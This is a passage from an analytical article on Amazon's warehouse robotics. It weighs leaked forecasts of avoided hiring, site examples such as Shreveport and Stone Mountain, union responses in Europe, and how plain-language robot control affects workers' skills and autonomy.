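Only the Stone Mountain forecast is about jobs that people already had. Press coverage often blurred the difference between replacing workers and avoiding new hires. *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (Nusca, 2025) correctly reported that Amazon would avoid hiring people, but the word "replace" in its title implies that those people already worked there.

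The documents deserve some weight because Amazon's staff wrote them to plan and budget, not to persuade the public. But they are forecasts, and the robotics team had a reason to be optimistic about its own machines. By the fall of 2024, the team had cut its plan's expected cost to less than $10 billion and raised the expected savings to $12.6 billion for 2025 through 2027.

### Shreveport and Stone Mountain

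The Shreveport site opened in 2024 as the template for Amazon's future robotic warehouses. Del Rey (2024) reported in *Inside Amazon’s massive robot rollout* that it was the first to combine eight of the company's robot systems in one building. It has about 1,000 robots and 2,000 employees. If that is a quarter fewer employees than the site would need without automation, it would otherwise need about 2,670, half of which is about 1,330.

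The forecast of "half as many" doesn't necessarily mean that Shreveport will lose 670 workers. If its volume grew by half, it would need about 4,000 people without automation and 2,000 with it, so its staff would stay the same.

Amazon planned to copy the design at about 40 sites by the end of 2027. If each site avoided 1,330 jobs, the total would be about 53,000, a third of the 160,000 that the automation team expected. Most of the avoided hiring would have to come from larger sites or other kinds of building, unless the forecast is too high.

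Stone Mountain, near Atlanta, is a clearer case of a shrinking workforce. Amazon expected the rebuilt warehouse to process 10% more items with as few as 2,800 people, which would raise output per worker by about 57%. It planned to reduce staff through attrition rather than layoffs and to rely more on temporary workers. Amazon told the newspaper that the final head count could change and that some other sites would have more employees after rebuilding.

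When a company cuts jobs through attrition, current workers keep theirs, so the cuts mostly affect people who would have applied. The Times interviewed a 28-year-old man living near Stone Mountain who had passed Amazon's initial screening but hadn't seen a job listing there for five months. One applicant's experience can't show that automation was the cause, but layoff counts leave out people like him.

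### Amazon's case

Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected the view of one group inside the company. Kelly Nantel, a spokeswoman, said Amazon planned to hire 250,000 people for the coming holiday season, but the company declined to say how many of those jobs would be permanent. The hiring figure doesn't subtract departures, so it gives little indication of whether the workforce is growing from year to year.

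Udit Madan, who runs Amazon's operations worldwide, said that Amazon has long used savings from automation to create jobs elsewhere, for example at new delivery depots in rural areas. A count of jobs at one robotic warehouse would not include those jobs.

Del Rey (2025), in *Amazon’s layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question*, asked Tye Brady, chief technologist at Amazon Robotics, whether a warehouse with 1,000 employees might have fewer as robots took on more of the work. "Not less," Brady said. He reasoned that robots let a site process more orders, which brings more sales, and that people still have to handle the unusual cases and look after the machines.

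Amazon's history partly supports him. Its US workforce more than tripled between 2018 and 2025, while it was installing large numbers of robots. But online shopping also surged during the pandemic, and Amazon would probably have hired many people with or without robots. If sales double between 2024 and 2033, volume will grow by about 8% a year, and the workforce will grow only if output per worker rises more slowly than volume.

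Brady's answer is also hard to reconcile with Stone Mountain, where Amazon's analysis projected that the warehouse would handle more items with fewer people. A *Wall Street Journal* analysis that Del Rey cites found that the average Amazon warehouse employed fewer people than at any time in 16 years. This is weaker evidence because Amazon has opened many small delivery sites that need few workers, which lowers the average even if no large warehouse cuts staff.

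Brady said in 2024 that he was not aiming for "lights out" warehouses, which run with hardly any people. But the Times reported that Amazon was trying to create warehouses with few people for its fastest deliveries. Those plans were for the United States, but Amazon is now also expanding sub-same-day delivery in Europe. It has not said how many people the new sites will need.

The shortage of workers also supports Amazon's case. According to Quartz, more robots could help the company cope with its high staff turnover, and Del Rey had earlier reported that some Amazon teams warned of running out of people to hire. Where Amazon can't fill its vacancies, a robot that removes the need for a hire doesn't deprive anyone of a job, but in a town with high unemployment it does.

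### Thirty percent more technicians

Amazon also cites Shreveport as an example of robots creating work, saying the site needs 30% more people in maintenance and engineering roles. This is plausible, since 1,000 robots need a lot of repair, but the 30% increase applies to a small group of workers.

More than 160 of Shreveport's 2,000 employees, or about 8%, are robotics technicians. If 160 is 30% more than a conventional site would have, that site would have about 123, so robots added about 37 jobs. By the estimate above, automation had by then removed the need for about 670 others. Amazon may also count other roles as maintenance and engineering, but even if that group had 400 people, the increase would be only about 92.

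The new jobs pay more. Technicians at Shreveport earned at least $24.45 an hour in 2025, about 25% more than the $19.50 starting wage for regular hourly workers. Almost 5,000 people had gone through Amazon's mechatronics apprenticeship since 2019, equal to about 0.4% of the company's US workforce.

More than 300,000 employees worldwide, 30,000 of them in the UK, have taken part in Career Choice, a training program Amazon funds. Its subjects include cybersecurity and renewable energy, so many participants may be preparing to leave warehouse work.

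IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026) reported in October on Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, which uses hundreds of robots and where workers have been moving into technical roles. A senior manager there was less sure than Brady, saying the long-term effect on jobs was uncertain.

### Why a firm can grow while total employment falls

Even if Amazon's own workforce grows, total employment may not. Suppose two companies each ship a million parcels a year with 100 workers. Company A buys robots that raise its output per worker by half, cuts its prices and wins customers from company B. A now ships 1.65 million parcels and B ships 500,000:

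A: 1,650,000 / 15,000 = 110 workers

B: 500,000 / 10,000 = 50 workers

A's staff has grown by 10% and B's has halved. Customers buy slightly more than before, but total employment has dropped from 200 to 160. To bring it back to 200 with B unchanged, A would have to ship 2.25 million parcels, so the whole market would have to grow by 37.5%.

For this reason, a study that compares firms with and without robots can make robots look better for jobs than they are. Researchers would see that A grew and B shrank, and might conclude that robots create jobs, although B shrank because of A's robots. Growing firms are also more likely to buy robots, which skews the comparison further in the same direction. A study of a whole region or industry can include both companies, but researchers then have to separate the effect of robots from the effects of recessions, trade and everything else that changes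 local employment.

In Amazon's case, the company that loses business may be a shop rather than another warehouse operator. If people in a town buy more online, local stores may need fewer staff, and Amazon's figures don't include those job losses. They also leave out some job gains, such as those at robot suppliers or at businesses where customers spend the money they save.

Amazon uses a very broad count when it says it supports more than 1.5 million jobs in Europe, including over 600,000 at small businesses that sell through its site. Some of those businesses would have sold their goods in other ways, so this is not an estimate of how many jobs would disappear without Amazon.

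Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who studies automation and won the Nobel Prize in 2024, told the Times that no other company has as strong an incentive to automate as Amazon. He expects others to follow once Amazon finds a profitable way to do it. He warned that if the plans work, Amazon will become "a net job destroyer, not a net job creator".

His first point is the stronger one, because a method that Amazon proves at 40 sites could spread to warehouses that together employ far more people. His warning goes a little further than the documents support. If Amazon's US workforce stays flat, as the executives hoped, the company will neither add nor cut jobs overall. It would become a net destroyer of jobs only if sites like Stone Mountain lose jobs faster than new sites add them, or if the count includes jobs at its competitors.

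The documents discuss replacing "automation" and "AI" with "advanced technology", and "robot" with "cobot", which suggests a machine that works with people. Amazon says it doesn't insist that executives avoid certain terms. Fox and Shorey (2025), in *How Augmentation-Washing Hides Labor Automation*, object to Amazon's wording, arguing that the language of collaboration hides the replacement of workers.

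Their criticism applies quite well to Proteus. Calling the robot an assistant describes how it may help an employee who works beside it, but leaves out the possibility that Amazon will need fewer people to push carts.

### What European unions want

Coverage of the June announcement included little from European unions, and neither Davey nor Min quoted a union or an independent economist. The unions' recent statements about Amazon are mostly about pay, the pace of work and power in the workplace, so their case on robots has to be inferred from them.

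GMB, a British general union with more than 620,000 members, accused Amazon of causing "huge damage in towns and cities" in *Amazon job cuts 'show company for what it is'* (2026). The statement, made in January, was about 16,000 job cuts worldwide. According to Retail Gazette's *Job cuts show Amazon ‘cannot be trusted’, says union* (2026), the British jobs at risk were corporate ones, probably numbering in the hundreds. The statement is therefore not evidence about warehouse robots.

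GMB also has trouble putting pressure on Amazon. *GMB union is having a hard time unionizing Amazon workers* explains that the union and its allies can organize protests outside the warehouses but have been unable to gain much of a presence inside.

UNI Global Union, an international federation of service-sector unions, has focused on the pace of work. In a statement published by UNI Europa (2024), UNI Global Union's general secretary, Christy Hoffman, accused Amazon of enforcing punishing productivity standards and ignoring safety recommendations. If robots raise output per worker, some of the increase may come from people working faster, so pace is probably the unions' most direct concern for workers who keep their jobs.

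In Germany, the services union ver.di wants a collective agreement, a binding contract on pay and conditions. It called strikes at eleven Amazon sites on Black Friday last month, according to dpa's *Verdi bestreikt elf Amazon-Standorte am Black Friday* (2026). Amazon rejected the union's accusations. The company raises wages in Germany every year, most recently this July, but Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Amazon zahlt Mitarbeitern mehr Geld* reported that ver.di remained critical and called for a more far-reaching step.

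The best argument for a collective agreement is that a company can change its mind about a raise or a hiring plan. Nobody can enforce Amazon's pledge of 25,000 jobs. A contract could, for example, give workers whose tasks go to a robot the right to retraining or to another job at the same pay. Amazon could reply that such terms would make it slower to adapt, and that a warehouse that can't modernize may lose its work to one that can.

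Fairwork (2024), a research project based at the University of Oxford, studied Amazon's UK warehouses and found that some workers feared losing their jobs to robots in the longer term. It also found that AI and robotics had left workers feeling more isolated, which the researchers considered a reason collective representation matters.

### What a works council could ask for

German workers also have works councils, which they elect to represent them at their own sites. Adrian Zempel chairs the council at Dortmund, one of the warehouses Amazon is modernizing. In late October, members of the European Parliament visited Dortmund, Mönchengladbach and Katowice in Poland to look into working conditions. Zempel told them that in countries such as the US, Canada and Poland, workers who miss performance targets sometimes receive automated warnings, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Arbeiten gegen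 den Countdown* (2026). He said German labor law does not allow this.

Staff at the Dortmund site told the visitors that missed targets lead only to neutral feedback talks. Zempel said that even these talks feel like a serious consequence to workers. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the Parliament, said that workers did not know which data Amazon used to set their pace.

A manager could use the new Proteus's log of typed requests to see how long a packer waited before calling for another cart. The same log could have different consequences for workers in Dortmund and Katowice, even if the robots and software were identical.

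A works council would therefore have good reason to ask for a written agreement on how long Amazon keeps the requests, who can read them, and whether they may count in a performance review. It could also ask whose request takes priority and whether workers may ignore the robot when it arrives early. The council would do best to raise these questions before the first robots arrive, while Amazon can still change the software cheaply.

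The number of jobs is harder to negotiate site by site. A council in Dortmund can bargain over its own warehouse, but the number of people needed there depends on how Amazon divides parcels among its warehouses.

### Does plain language lower the skill required?

Plain-language control lowers the skill needed to give a robot an order. If the system interprets her request correctly, a packer who has never used fleet software could call for a cart on her first day.

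Workers using plain-language control still need to know what to ask for. Someone has to notice that line 3 is about to run out of work, that a load looks unstable or that a truck has arrived early. Experienced workers know these things better than new ones, and plain-language control could make their experience more valuable by letting them act on it directly instead of looking for a supervisor.

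Whether that happens depends more on who is allowed to instruct the robot than on its language model. Amazon could let everyone on the floor send requests, or only team leaders. Fairwork found that the software Amazon uses to manage and monitor UK warehouse staff left them "very little latitude for decision-making". Letting anyone send the robot requests would give them slightly more. If only team leaders can, the people who used to push the carts lose that task without gaining any say in how it is done.

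Employees may also have few decisions left to make, because Amazon has little reason to have people type requests for trips that software can schedule. They would then direct the robot mainly when something unusual happened. Del Rey saw a similar task near Nashville in 2024, when a worker used a joystick to move a malfunctioning robot.

Letting more workers direct robots probably won't raise pay by itself. Employers pay more for scarce skills, and if anyone can direct a robot, doing so becomes an ordinary part of the job, like using a scanner. The better wages at Shreveport go to people who can repair the machines, and workers don't learn to do that by giving robots plain-language instructions.

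Amazon says its robots free employees for "higher-skilled roles", such as managing the flow of inventory and checking quality. Some workers will get those roles, but Amazon can also use the freed time for more packing or to run shifts with fewer people. If a robot takes over two hours of cart-pushing from each of eight packers on a shift, it frees 16 hours of work, enough for Amazon to schedule two fewer people.
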